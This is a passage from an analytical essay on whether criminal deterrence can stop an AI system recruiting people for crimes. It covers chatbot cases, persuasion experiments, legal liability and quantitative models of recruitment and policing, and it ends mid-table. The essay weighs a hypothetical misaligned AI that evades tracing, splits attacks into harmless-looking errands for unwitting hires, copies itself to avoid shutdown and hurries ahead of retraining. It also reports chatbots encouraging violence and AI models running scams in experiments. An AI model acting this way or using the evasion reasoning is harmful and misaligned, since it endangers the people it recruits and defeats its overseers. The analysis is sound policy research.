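The market for this kind of work still seems small. YeckehZaare checked two rival sites in August 2026 and found four open tasks on one and none on the other. An AI could instead use ordinary freelance sites, where nobody has counted how many clients are AI systems.

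### Two men and their chatbots

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, then 19, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had spent weeks talking to Sarai, a companion he had created on the chatbot app Replika. When he told Sarai he was an assassin, it replied, "I'm impressed." It called his plan to kill the Queen "very wise" and told him he would be able to do it. In 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years.

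Krook argues that a human who had encouraged Chail in this way would probably have been guilty as an accessory. English law requires very little encouragement. The Court of Appeal has suggested that if someone tells a man that he is going to kill the man's wife, and the husband answers "oh goody", that could be enough.

But Sarai did not recruit Chail. According to Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms*, the judge accepted that the chatbot had influenced a vulnerable defendant, but noted that he had intended to kill before he began talking to it. The case shows that a chatbot can strengthen an existing intention to kill, which is much easier than creating one. Chail was also mentally ill and had told Sarai that he wanted to die, so the threat of a long prison sentence was unlikely to deter him.

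In a more recent American case, the chatbot allegedly supplied the plan. *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) describes a lawsuit over the death of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man who talked to Google's Gemini as if it were his wife. He came to believe that it was conscious and trapped in a warehouse near Miami's airport. The lawsuit alleges that Gemini sent him to stage a "catastrophic accident" there and destroy all records and witnesses. In September 2025 he went to the area with knives and tactical gear to intercept a truck that never appeared. He killed himself a few days later.

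In a lawsuit, Gavalas's father alleges that his son thought he had been chosen for a mission involving a fully sentient superintelligence (Angelo, 2026). No court has ruled on the father's allegations. Google replied that Gemini is designed not to encourage real-world violence, had told Gavalas that it was an AI, and had repeatedly referred him to a crisis hotline.

Even if the allegations are true, Gemini may have been continuing a story that a vulnerable man took to be real, rather than pursuing a purpose of its own. Whether it had a purpose makes little difference to deterrence, because a man who believes his wife is locked in a warehouse probably isn't thinking about the sentence for breaking in.

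Neither case shows how common such influence is. Journalists and courts hear about the conversations that end in violence or death, but not about the far larger number in which a chatbot talks someone out of a bad idea or has no effect.

### Experiments on persuasion

In a 2025 study by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, 900 Americans debated set topics with either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political party, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64 per cent of the comparisons that had a winner. Without those facts, it was about as persuasive as they were.

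Personal details may matter less than this suggests. Also in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models in political conversations with almost 77,000 people. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and giving it better instructions made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual had a smaller effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

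Both studies measured opinions, which people can change without losing anything. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct quiz answers while a persuader tried to influence their choices. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for wrong answers, accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points, roughly twice as much as with human persuaders, even though the humans could earn bonuses for succeeding.

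Margarita Leib and colleagues (2024) studied lying for money, which is a little closer to crime. They asked people to report the result of a private die roll and paid more for higher numbers. Advice that encouraged lying made people more dishonest, and AI-written advice worked as well as human-written advice, even when participants knew that an AI had written it. Advice to be honest had no clear effect.

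These experiments used models now several generations old, so current ones are probably more persuasive. But lying about a die roll for a small bonus is very different from setting fire to a house, and no ethics committee would approve an experiment that tried to persuade people to commit arson.

However, a recruiter may only need to change people's factual beliefs, like those in the quiz, rather than their morals. The threat of punishment doesn't deter a recruit who believes that the job is legal or that nobody gets caught. An AI could probably change those beliefs more easily than it could make someone willing to go to prison. The Dutch researchers who advertised for money mules on Instagram found that claiming the work was legal attracted about as many clicks as promising thousands of euros.

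### People who sympathise with an AI

An AI might not need to deceive people who already want to help it. Many people have some sympathy for AI systems, but holding a view about AI, being attached to an AI, and being willing to break the law for it are different things. The first two are lawful and common.

The Sentience Institute, an American research group, found in 2023 that one in five American adults believed some AI systems were already sentient. Thirty-eight per cent supported legal rights for sentient AI, but 69 per cent supported banning it, so many of those who favour such rights in principle would apparently prefer that sentient AI not be built. Holding these views no more makes someone a potential saboteur than believing in animal rights does.

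Attachment to a particular model can be stronger. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Many described it as a friend or partner. Some campaigned again before OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in early 2026. The protesters used petitions, posts and cancelled subscriptions, as customers do when a company drops a product they love.

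In a 2025 essay, Adele Lopez described people she had found online who believed they had awakened a personality in a chatbot, usually GPT-4o. Some posted its manifestos, shared prompts intended to make the same personality appear in other people's chats, or campaigned for AI rights. Lopez called this "parasitic AI" because the behaviour helps the personality spread, sometimes at the user's expense, though that doesn't mean the model planned any of it. Her evidence came mostly from public posts, so it can't show how common such people are or how many of them would do anything illegal.

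A few people have made real sacrifices for an AI. In 2022, Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, became convinced that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. The risk of losing a well-paid job did not stop him from publishing his conversations with it, and Google dismissed him for breaking its confidentiality rules. But losing a job is much milder than prison, and Lemoine acted openly, hoping to persuade the public.

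If the lawsuit's account is accurate, Gavalas is the closest example of someone preparing to commit a serious crime for an AI's sake. But he was deluded, so his case is poor evidence about people who have thought calmly about AI rights and reached an unusual conclusion. Human recruiters rarely find saboteurs who are committed to the cause, and most of those Russia found still wanted payment.

### Whether prosecution would deter sympathisers

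Nobody has studied how people who sympathise with AI systems respond to the threat of punishment. Most have jobs, families and only a mild interest in AI, so the threat should deter them about as much as it deters anyone else. It might deter some devoted users more, because prison would also cut them off from the AI.

The threat of punishment is likely to be much weaker against someone who thinks that an AI is conscious and that its developer is about to delete it. That person would see illegally copying the model as a rescue, and a trial as a chance to argue the case in public. Some animal-rights activists already take animals from farms openly and welcome prosecution for this reason. An AI seeking help could encourage the belief that it was in danger, whether or not it was.

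Prosecution could also win new supporters for the cause. As with mass detention in Northern Ireland, the risk of backlash is probably greatest if the authorities target people who have broken no law, such as those who only hold an opinion or are attached to a chatbot. Prosecuting someone for stealing a model or damaging a data centre is easier to justify.

### Whom the law can punish

If an AI arranged a crime, the person it hired might be the only one a court could punish. Krook works through five scenarios, including an AI that breaks the law while pursuing a lawful goal, a user who deliberately asks for a crime, and a user nobody can identify. In each, he considers the user, the developer, the hired person and the AI.

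He finds clear criminal liability in only one scenario, that of the user who asks for the crime. In ten, liability depends on what someone knew, intended or neglected, and in nine there is none. The tally overstates the problem, because five of those nine concern the AI itself, which a court cannot convict because it has no legal personality. The tally also doesn't measure how often each scenario would occur.

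In all five scenarios, the hired person's liability depends on what they knew. English law treats someone who unknowingly carries out another person's crime as an "innocent agent". Krook gives the example of an old case in which Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple and she passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder, but not his wife. The rule works well when someone like Saunders can be convicted, but if an AI takes his place and nobody asked it to commit a crime, there may be no guilty person.

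Krook proposes to narrow this gap partly through strict liability for users and hired people where the risk is common knowledge, so that prosecutors would not have to prove a guilty mind. He also expects courts to develop a duty for hired people to take reasonable care when they deal with AI agents. For example, someone who accepted a suspiciously large money transfer on an agent's instructions would be negligent if he did not check what it was for.

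He argues for liability in general on the grounds that victims deserve justice and that "without liability there is no deterrent." His reasons for strict liability in particular are that it makes people vigilant, deters others and places the risk on those who do dangerous business, such as chemical manufacturers. But he gives these reasons when discussing AI developers, and they apply much better to a company that can test its product before release than to a worker who has a short description and an offer of $10.

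Like Singapore's offence for careless money mules, the proposal could deter people who suspect something and decide not to ask. But it can't deter someone who sees only a harmless errand. In one of Krook's examples, a terrorist's AI agent hires a different person for each of five jobs: buying fertiliser, buying a backpack, renting storage space, finding out where a major sporting event will take place, and buying tickets for it. Each job is legal and ordinary, and its danger isn't common knowledge, so Krook's rule wouldn't cover any of the five people.

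If the law did punish the people hired, they would still have no way to tell which errand helps a terrorist. Punishment could therefore stop that rare errand only by frightening people away from ordinary ones too.

A duty to take care when dealing with AI agents is also weak if workers don't know when they are dealing with one. On RentAHuman in February 2026, a worker who checked the client's label would nearly always have read "human". The duty would make more sense if platforms had to label AI clients accurately, but an AI could still try to avoid suspicion by giving each person a smaller and duller part of the job.

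Strict liability would also face legal obstacles in the United States. According to a legal analysis published by Mondaq, constitutional due process generally forbids imprisoning someone without proof of personal blame. A fine might be possible but would be a weaker threat.

American law may leave less of a gap than Krook fears when someone can identify the company or person behind an AI. Baker McKenzie (2026), an international law firm, concludes that the people and organisations behind an AI agent are generally accountable for it, and notes that California now bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. This mainly helps victims who sue for compensation. Criminal cases are harder because a company or individual would have to be at least reckless, according to the law professor Ryan Calo in Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks,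 Co-Director says* (2026).

When nobody can identify the AI's user, the hired person may be the only suspect the police can find. Krook warns that this would give the police a strong incentive to hold that person responsible. Courts might then convict more proxies without reaching the person or AI system that hired them.

### Deterring the AI itself

In a 2024 article, the legal scholars Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor use the term "hard AI crime" for cases where an AI does something that would be a crime if a human did it, but no person or machine can fairly be blamed. One of their examples is a trading system that manipulates a market despite its designers' best efforts to prevent this.

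One proposal is to deter the AI itself, under a system separate from criminal law, instead of looking for someone to blame. Its proponents argue that an AI could fit the economic theory of crime better than any human does, because it could count a sanction against an option and choose a better one without needing to feel guilt or fear.

Penalizing the AI is an attractive way to deter a recruiter that sends other people to take its risks. If the AI expected to lose something whenever its recruits committed a crime, hiring an unwitting courier or a desperate student would no longer protect it from the penalty.

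Krook objects that AI systems are hard to punish. If the authorities shut down one running copy, the user can start another. If they shut down the whole model, they also shut down every copy that did nothing wrong. An AI might also copy itself elsewhere before anyone acts.

Copying matters less if the AI's goal is a particular result rather than the survival of a particular copy. A trading system that loses its profits whenever it manipulates the market has a reason to stop, however many copies of it exist. But this works only if its designers made it count the sanction as a loss, and the designers of a misaligned AI may well have failed at this too.

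A sanction could still deter such an AI if it blocked one of the AI's own goals, such as continued operation, money or computing power. As with a human criminal, the AI would also have to predict that someone would probably trace the crime to it. Hiring people who don't know who their client is would make tracing less likely.

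## How selection and replacement weaken a threat: a worked example

If nobody can find or sanction an AI recruiter, courts can punish only the people it hires. How much that limits the recruiter depends on how many people are willing to do the work, how many it needs, and what it loses when the police catch one. A small model helps show how these factors interact. Except for the few taken from named sources, its inputs are illustrative, so how the results change with the inputs matters more than their exact values.

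### Who accepts the job

Suppose that a person accepts a criminal job when

*w* + *m* > *e* + *q* × *h*

where *w* is what the pay is worth to him, *m* is his personal motive for doing it, *e* is the effort, *q* is the chance of punishment as he sees it, and *h* is the harm he thinks punishment would do him. Everything except *q* is in pounds.

This simplifies the rule in *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), a reprint of his 1968 article. Becker counted an offender's gain as "monetary plus psychic", so it can include satisfaction as well as cash. In the table, the recruiter offers £500 to four people, and the last two columns show how each responds to harsher punishment.

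| Person | Value of pay (*w*) | Motive (*m*) | Effort (*e*) | Perceived chance (*q*) | Accepts if *h* is £20,000? | Accepts if *h* is £30,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | £500 | £0 | £100 | 10% | No | No |
| Ignorant | £500 | £0 | £100 | 0% | Yes | Yes |
| Desperate | £2,500 | £0 | £100 | 10% | Yes | No |
| Convinced | £500 | £3,000 | £100 | 10% | Yes | Yes |

The ordinary person refuses because the effort and the expected punishment come to £2,100. The ignorant person thinks the job is legal, so *q* is zero and the expected punishment is zero however severe the sentence.

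The desperate person needs £500 to avoid eviction, so it is worth as much to him as £2,500 would be to someone with savings. The harsher punishment deters him only if the offer stays the same. Each extra pound is worth five to him, so the recruiter can win him back by offering a little over £620. About £120 more is therefore enough to recruit him despite £1,000 of extra expected punishment. Poverty may also reduce *h*, because, as Becker points out, a prison sentence costs less to someone who would have earned less outside.

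The convinced person would refuse only if *h* rose to £34,000. Someone who would welcome a trial as a chance to make speeches might have a negative *h*, so a higher chance of arrest would make the job more attractive.

Under this rule, doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling its harm. Most research finds that people respond more to the chance, so the model probably makes longer sentences look more effective than they are.

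### Choosing from a million people

Becker recognised that people differ in wealth, age, education and much else, but he worked with averages "for simplicity". Averages are reasonable for estimating the total number of burglaries, which depends on everyone who might commit one. They are much less useful for predicting how a threat affects a recruiter who needs only a few people and can ignore everyone it deters.

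Suppose a recruiter contacts 1,000,000 people, of whom 1,000 (0.1 per cent) would accept if there were no punishment. If the threat of prison deters 90 per cent of those 1,000, an unusually large effect for any law, 100 people would still accept. A recruiter that needs 20 people would then have five candidates for every place. The threat would have to deter more than 98 per cent to leave the recruiter with fewer than 20.

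A second, equally large increase in the sentence will probably deter few of the remaining 100, even though the first deterred 90 per cent of the original 1,000. The people who remain are those who didn't know about the threat, needed the money too badly or cared too much about the cause. If 50 of them think the job is legal, a longer sentence can't bring the number below 50.

The threat still raises the recruiter's costs, because finding 20 people now takes 200,000 contacts on average instead of 20,000. The extra 180,000 contacts would cost £3.6 million at £20 each, which few recruiters could afford, but only £1,800 at a penny each. The threat is equally frightening in both cases, but it is a serious obstacle only when contacting people is expensive.

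### Why scammers put most people off

Fraudsters face the same problem of finding a few suitable people in a large crowd. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, asked why they tell such an obviously suspicious story. In one online collection of scam emails, 51 per cent mentioned Nigeria as the source of the money, and another 34 per cent named another West African country. Since the scammers make the story up, they could presumably choose a less suspicious place.

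Herley argues that the emails are meant to put most people off. Sending them costs almost nothing, but everybody who replies takes up a lot of the scammer's time. A more believable email would attract more replies, many from people who would correspond for a while and then realise it was a scam. An absurd one discourages those people at the start, so the scammer can concentrate on the most gullible. He loses some people who would have paid, but he makes more money overall.

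Let *d* be the share of people who would eventually pay, *G* the net gain from each of them, and *C* the cost of working on someone who doesn't pay. Working on everybody is profitable only if

*d* > *C* ÷ (*G* + *C*)

If one person in 100 would pay, each success has to bring in more than 99 times the cost of a failure. Herley guesses that at most one person in 10,000 would fall for the Nigerian story, so the scammer has to be very selective.

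As suitable people become rarer, the scammer also has to give up on many of those who remain, because telling them apart from everyone else costs too much. In one of Herley's examples, where *G* is nine times *C*, reducing *d* from 10 per cent to 1 per cent cuts the number of victims by a factor of almost 24. At very low densities, a tenfold fall in *d* can cut the number about a thousandfold.

This supports the constraint view more than the example of the million people suggests. A threat that deters nine in ten willing recruits reduces *d* tenfold, and if conversations are expensive, the recruiter may lose far more than nine tenths of the people it would have hired. But the argument depends on *C* being greater than zero. Herley notes that when failures cost nothing, making a profit is easy as long as there are some victims to find.

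Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, predicted that language models would remove most of this work. One scammer could run hundreds or thousands of conversations at once, and so could pursue people who would never have believed the Nigerian story.

The cost has since become very low. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, told ten AI models to play a seller who gives away furniture but wants a delivery fee in advance, a common scam on online marketplaces. The same models played the buyers. One model refused every time, but eight took part in almost every conversation, and the buyer paid in 61 per cent of the 1,200 conversations. Running both sides cost at most $18, or 1.5 cents per conversation. Real buyers may be harder to fool than simulated ones, but talking to them shouldn't cost much more.

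At that price, if one person in 1,000 is willing, the recruiter can afford to talk to everybody as long as each recruit is worth more than about $15 to it. If the threat of prison cuts that share to one in 10,000, each recruit has to be worth more than about $150. Squire's successful scams usually ended by the seller's third turn, whereas persuading someone to commit a serious crime could take months. If that made each conversation a hundred times as expensive, a recruit would have to be worth about $15,000, which would rule out recruiting people for graffiti but perhaps not for a major attack.

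Even when talking to candidates takes little effort, a recruiter still has to filter them, because the wrong person may call the police. The recruiter's choice is harder than that of Herley's scammer, whose ridiculous email most people delete and forget. An openly criminal offer gives everyone who refuses it something to report. A harmless-looking offer is safer to send, but it attracts people who may back out when they learn what the job involves.

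### Replacing people who are caught

In the mid-1990s, police in Milwaukee made 94 drug arrests at one street corner in three months. The cases were easy to prosecute, but the corner's drug market continued to thrive. The National Research Council's *The Growth of Incarceration in the United States* (2014) explains that almost anyone can start selling drugs on the street, and that newcomers tend to overestimate the rewards and underestimate the risks. So when police arrest a dealer, someone else soon takes over.

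Let *p* be the actual chance that the police stop an attempt, as distinct from *q*, the chance of punishment that the proxy perceives. If the recruiter can keep trying with new people, and each attempt has the same chance of failing, then one success takes on average

1 ÷ (1 − *p*)

attempts. That is two attempts when *p* is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. The recruiter may be unlucky, of course. At 0.9, it has about a 12 per cent chance of failing 20 times in a row.

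Even if police did extremely well and stopped nine attempts in ten, a recruiter that loses nothing when a proxy goes to prison would still get the job done by sending replacements. A higher *p*, the chance that an attempt is stopped, would mainly affect the proxies. For each successful attempt, police would catch one person on average when *p* is 0.5 and nine when it is 0.9.

However, each failed attempt also uses up a willing person. The number of successes a recruiter can expect, if it uses each person once, is

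willing people × (1 − *p*)

The recruiter needs 20 successes. With the 100 people who remain willing after the threat of prison, it can expect 50 when *p* is 0.5 but only ten when *p* is 0.9. Without the threat, 1,000 people would have been willing, and it could have expected 100 successes even at 0.9. Deterrence and policing together can therefore defeat a recruiter that neither would have stopped alone, but only if the recruiter can't contact another million people.

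A recruiter might also switch to a method that the police watch less closely. Crawford, Reuter and colleagues (1988), in *Simulation of Adaptive Response*, modelled drug smugglers who could change routes. Seizing more drugs on a few routes had little effect, because the smugglers moved elsewhere. Spreading the extra effort at random worked much better, since smugglers can avoid a risky route only if they can estimate the risk. Using the same kind of model, Caulkins, Crawford and Reuter (1993), in a paper with the same title, warned that simple estimates may overstate what seizures achieve if smugglers have a fallback, such as taking small loads overland.

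The same warning applies to 1 ÷ (1 − *p*). If the police measure *p* on one messaging app and the recruiter moves to another, their figure will be too high. But arrests can also raise *p* by teaching investigators how the recruiter works.

### When replacement fails

Suppose a plan consists of ten tasks that must all succeed on the first attempt, and the police have a 10 per cent chance of stopping each one. The chance that the plan succeeds is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. If the recruiter could repeat any task that failed, it would need about 11 attempts on average to complete all ten.

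Now suppose the police double their success rate to 0.2. The plan that allows no failures succeeds only 11 per cent of the time, while the recruiter that can try again needs between 12 and 13 attempts on average instead of 11. Ordinary policing can therefore defeat a plan that one failure would ruin, but it does little to stop a recruiter that wants ten cars burned and has no deadline.

Contacting large numbers of people creates a different weakness. If each person contacted reports it with probability *r*, the chance of at least one report from *n* people is

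1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*

If one in 100,000 recipients reports a recruitment message, sending it to 100,000 people gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one report. Grimes (2016) used similar mathematics in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* to model how secrets get out as more people share them, with estimates from real scandals. A stranger who has just refused a criminal job usually has less reason to stay silent than a conspirator does, though many people don't bother to report suspicious messages.

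The threat of prison can make a report more likely even if it doesn't frighten anyone who is eventually hired, because the recruiter has to contact more people. Without the threat, the recruiter needed 20,000 contacts to find 20 people, which at the same reporting rate gives an 18 per cent chance of a report. With the threat, the recruiter needed 200,000 contacts, which raises the chance to 86 per cent, assuming that the threat doesn't discourage people from reporting.

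The pool can also be much smaller than it first appears. Suppose the job requires a skill, or access to a particular building, that only one willing person in 50 has. The original pool of 1,000 shrinks to 20, exactly the number needed, and a threat that deters 90 per cent of them leaves two. People with such skills or access often have good jobs, and so more to lose by going to prison, which means the threat might deter more than 90 per cent of them.

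Repeated work has a similar effect, because people get better at it and the recruiter learns whom to trust. A technical note by RAND, an American research organisation, models a smuggling market in which costs fall as smugglers gain experience. In such a market, arresting an experienced smuggler does more damage than arresting a beginner. When police arrested Lavrynovych, for example, EL lost a proxy he had already tested.

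Sometimes the scarce resource is a bank account. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which AI scammers sometimes talked, without knowing it, to AI decoys posing as victims. When a scammer asked a decoy for money, the scammer revealed a mule's bank account, which the defenders could report. The scammers began with 50 accounts and 1,000 contacts a day, and they ran out of accounts in every campaign. When they made eight times as many contacts, they ran out in about two hours instead of 16.

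That result depends on assuming that the scammers couldn't obtain new accounts during a campaign. It shows what happens to a recruiter that can talk to unlimited numbers of people but can't replace something else it needs. It doesn't show that mules are scarce. The simulated scammers also became unprofitable when decoys made up somewhere between 55 and 60 per cent of their contacts. Defenders would struggle to reach that share across the internet, but they might manage it in a small chat group.

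### Whether an AI would fit the assumptions

The ordinary person in the table, who understands the risk, would want more than £2,100 to work for an AI recruiter. At a *p* of 0.5, the recruiter needs 40 people for 20 successes. Paying them all in advance would cost more than £84,000, compared with £20,000 for people who would accept £500. A recruiter with little money therefore has a strong reason to look for ignorant, desperate or convinced people.

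Bad luck is also more likely to ruin an attacker with a small budget. Herley describes an attacker who has $10,000, spends $20 on each target and succeeds with one in 1,000. He has about a 60 per cent chance of running out of money before his first success, even if the average success would have made him rich.

Krook notes that an AI agent can already message and pay workers through ordinary freelance sites, and the prices offered on RentAHuman were mostly low. But the agent would first have to get the money and keep it where a bank or platform could not freeze it.

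Contacting a million people without anyone noticing would probably be harder. If a platform suspended each account after 500 unwanted messages, the recruiter would need 2,000 accounts. The recruiter could avoid sending these messages by advertising a job and waiting for applicants. Mehta and Deshkumar found that the site RentAHuman lacked even basic screening of its tasks. But a public advertisement reaches only people who use the site, and the police can read it too.

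An AI also might not know whom to approach. To learn which people are likely to accept, a recruiter needs many examples of people who have accepted, and these are rare. Herley calls this a Catch-22. An AI could collect examples faster than a human by holding more conversations, but each conversation is another chance for somebody to report it.

Patience is one of the more plausible advantages of an AI, because it doesn't get tired or discouraged after nine failures. But its time may be limited. Developers regularly replace their models, and a misaligned AI that expected retraining or shutdown would have a reason to hurry. If each attempt took a month, the ten attempts needed at a *p* of 0.9 would take most of a year. The AI could make them all at once, but then more people would know about its plans at the same time.

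The assumption that matters most is that arrests never lead back to the recruiter. Let *t* be the chance that an arrest leads investigators to it and ends its work. Each attempt then succeeds with probability 1 − *p*, exposes the recruiter with probability *p* × *t*, or fails without consequences. The chance of a success before exposure is

(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *p* + *p* × *t*)

If one arrest in 20 leads back to the recruiter, the recruiter will complete a single job 95 per cent of the time when *p* is 0.5 and 69 per cent of the time when *p* is 0.9. It will complete 20 jobs about 38 per cent of the time when *p* is 0.5, but less than once in 1,000 tries when *p* is 0.9. Even a small chance of exposure therefore makes it very hard to keep replacing people over many jobs, but not to complete one job.

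For an AI, *t* could be unusually high or close to zero. If the AI runs on its developer's computers, investigators might trace a proxy's phone to an account and then to the company's records, which might lead to the model being withdrawn. That could stop every attempt at once, whereas arresting one human handler leaves his colleagues free. If the AI runs on computers that nobody has traced to it, the phone may not help investigators find it.

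Investigators may be able to damage a recruiter without identifying it. *Send to which account?* (2025) evaluates a system that used AI decoys to talk with real scammers for five months, and explains that these conversations can reveal bank accounts and cryptocurrency wallets. Blocking an account hurts a recruiter, human or AI, that can't easily open another.

### What each view has to assume

The constraint view holds only if willing people are scarce or expensive to find, and if most of them know and care about the punishment. These conditions are plausible for a job that requires a trusted employee, but much less so for an errand that almost anyone could do, especially if an AI can talk to a thousand people for about $15.

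The replacement view holds only if the recruiter has a large supply of people and enough time to try again, and arrests reveal almost nothing about the recruiter. Then police who stop 90 per cent of attempts only force it to make about ten attempts for each completed job. But if only 100 people are willing, or one arrest in 20 exposes the recruiter, the same police can stop it from completing 20 jobs.

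Supporters of the detection view must assume that people notice and report what is happening, and that investigators can use the reports to block or find something the recruiter can't easily replace. If *t* is zero and new accounts are free, raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.9 only means the recruiter needs five times as many attempts per success. Nobody can yet estimate *t* for an AI recruiter, because no case has been documented.

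## Reporting, leniency and blocking as alternatives to harsher sentences

A recruit who tells the police about an offer can stop a crime without anyone going to prison. Ukraine has worked hard to encourage this. In late 2024 its security service, the SBU, launched a reporting chatbot on Telegram, where Russian handlers find most of their Ukrainian recruits. The chatbot is called "Burn the FSB-man", after Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB). According to the SBU's *‘Burn the FSB-man’*, people can use it to report a handler's nickname or phone number, the app he used and the target he proposed.

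SBU and police officers also visit schools and universities. Olena Semykina, an adviser to the SBU's acting head, says in LB.ua's *The SBU chat-bot on recruitment attempts has already received over 18,000 reports* (2026) that the officers give students personal phone numbers to call at any hour. A few days after one visit in Ternopil region, a student reported a recruitment attempt. Semykina says the student's report prevented a crime and led to the handler being identified.

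### Whether more reports mean fewer attacks

The chatbot had received more than 5,000 reports by April 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “Bust FSB agent” chatbot receives 5,000 reports of Russian recruitment attempts* (2025), and more than 18,000 by February 2026. That is roughly 1,200 a month up to April 2025 and 1,300 a month after that.

Reports to the police from children have grown faster. The count was almost 50 in May 2025 (ZMINA's *Almost 50 children told police about attempted recruitment*) and had reached 74 by the end of that summer (the Kyiv Independent's *As Russia recruits Ukrainian teens for sabotage, Ukraine races to reach them*). In early 2026 it was over 130, though that figure includes reports from parents (Ukrinform's *Police receive over 130 reports of Russian intel attempting to recruit minors*). Euromaidan Press' *From "easy money" to murder* (2026) gives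 260 by August.

Children may have become more willing to report, or handlers may have approached more of them. Some who reported would have refused the job anyway, so their reports gave the police information but did not reduce the number of children willing to commit arson.

The SBU's later figures don't fit officials' claims that the campaign works. Vasyl Bohdan, the head of Ukraine's juvenile police, told the Kyiv Independent in 2025 that successful recruitment of children had fallen "exponentially" over the past year. The SBU arrested roughly 175 minors as recruits in the year and a half to mid-2025. InternetUA's *Спецслужби Росії завербували 365 неповнолітніх українців* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the SBU had counted 365 minors recruited since the start of 2024, which leaves about 190 for the second year and a half. The SBU may not have counted arrests and recruits in quite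 the same way, but after an exponential fall the second number should have been far smaller than the first.

According to LB.ua (2026), Semykina has also said that the SBU prevents 80 per cent of sabotage and terrorist attacks. But the Security Service of Ukraine's *‘The FSB will become anyone to make you a traitor’* (2026) reports more than 300 such acts in 2026, of which the authorities solved 249 and prevented 84. They therefore prevented at most 28 per cent and solved about 80 per cent. Perhaps Semykina meant the share solved, or the SBU defines prevention more broadly.

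The police figures for terrorist attacks don't show prevention improving either. In 2026 the authorities had registered 31 attacks by August and stopped another 14 in preparation, or 31 per cent of the total. For 2025 the figures are 61 attacks and 27 stopped. Euromaidan Press counts the 27 among the 61, which would make the proportion stopped 44 per cent, while Ukrinform describes them as additional, which would make it 31 per cent. The proportion therefore either fell or stayed the same while reports from children were rising quickly. It might have been lower without those reports.

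Nobody seems to have published an independent evaluation of the campaign, though one would be fairly easy to design. Officers choose a certain number of schools in each region, and Lviv's regional administration says that pupils from 200 schools there have had the lectures. If the SBU chose schools at random, researchers could compare schools that had a visit with schools that didn't, looking at how many pupils reported being approached and how many were arrested.

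Even a good result would not show which part of the campaign had worked. Its video stresses that punishment is inevitable, while its lectures explain how handlers operate and whom to call. Officers also warn children that a handler may blow them up along with the parcel they carry. A teenager who refuses to take part after hearing this may be more afraid of the recruiter than of the courts.

### Israel's "Easy Money" campaign

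Israel began its own campaign in July 2025, on radio, news websites and social media. According to JNS, the government wanted to show how easily someone can slip into working for Iran and to stress that the penalty can reach 15 years in prison. Cyprus Mail's *National advertising blitz urges Israelis not to spy for Iran* (2025) describes an advertisement in which a father eats with his family before a caption about money appears. The authorities later enlisted rabbis too. Security officials asked Yigal Cohen, a rabbi with a large following on social media, to record a warning, according to the Israeli outlet Arutz Sheva.

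The first aim may matter more than the second, because New Lines Magazine reports that most of the people arrested thought they had answered a genuine job offer. Describing how recruiters typically approach people could help such people recognise an attempt, and the penalty might then deter them too.

Nobody seems to have evaluated this campaign either. By the summer of 2026 prosecutors had filed indictments in more than 60 cases, but that number, like the earlier arrest figures, can't show whether people refuse more often.

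### When a recruit has little to tell

One objection to relying on reports is that a recruit often knows only his handler's account name. Israel's experience supports this objection. i24NEWS's *More than 100 Israelis report Iranian recruitment attempts* says that most of the reports concerned fake profiles that the security services already knew about. Repeated reports of the same profile add very little information.

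A name is also useless if nobody will act on it. A Ukrainian member of parliament told the Kyiv Independent that, as far as the public knows, the authorities send requests to Telegram and receive no answers. He and others had proposed a bill allowing the government to restrict messaging services that hide their ownership or funding, but it made no progress. In one survey, 86 per cent of Ukrainians aged 16 to 35 used Telegram daily. Blocking it would cut off far more people seeking news of the war than sabotage work.

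Investigators sometimes identify handlers. Ukraine arrested two groups of teenagers in Kharkiv who had photographed air defences as part of a supposed game, then charged a police officer from Russia's Krasnodar region in his absence, according to The Record's *Ukraine uncovers Russian spy network recruiting teens for espionage*. The charge can't stop him from recruiting more teenagers while he remains in Russia. Reports seem more useful for stopping the reported job than for catching whoever ordered it.

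Recruiters have tried to sabotage the chatbot, apparently because they think it does them some harm. The Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU warns how to avoid fake pages of Burn the FSB-man chatbot* describes fake copies with almost the same address. Someone who uses a fake copy to report being approached may be reporting it to the recruiters.

Recruiters can also change how they reach people. JNS's *Thousands of Israelis receive text messages from Tehran’s spies* describes a mass text message that openly invited Israelis to work with Iranian intelligence. Any recipient could report it, but few would have mistaken it for a job offer, so it would have attracted mainly people who knew what they were doing. If better warnings force Iran to recruit this way, its remaining recruits will be mainly people whom the threat of prison might deter.

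### Why a heavy sentence can keep a recruit quiet

Someone who has refused an offer can report it without much fear. Reporting is harder for someone who has already photographed a building or sprayed graffiti, because reporting the handler means admitting an offence. But he knows more than someone who refused, and the handler may soon ask him to do something worse.

Suppose that a court would sentence him to *s* years if police caught him, and that he puts the chance of this at *q* if he stops now and keeps quiet. If he confesses, he is certain to be convicted but receives a discount *k*, so he serves (1 − *k*) × *s* years. Thinking only about prison, he confesses if

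(1 − *k*) × *s* < *q* × *s*, which means that *k* > 1 − *q*

The length of the sentence doesn't affect whether a percentage discount persuades an offender to come forward, because a longer sentence increases the expected punishment for staying silent and for coming forward in the same proportion. An offender who thinks he has a 10 per cent chance of being caught will come forward only for a discount of more than 90 per cent. If he is already under arrest and puts his chance of conviction at 90 per cent, he will talk for any discount over 10 per cent.

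The table shows what each can expect if the discount is one third.

| Recruit | Sentence | Expected years if he stays silent | Years if he talks |
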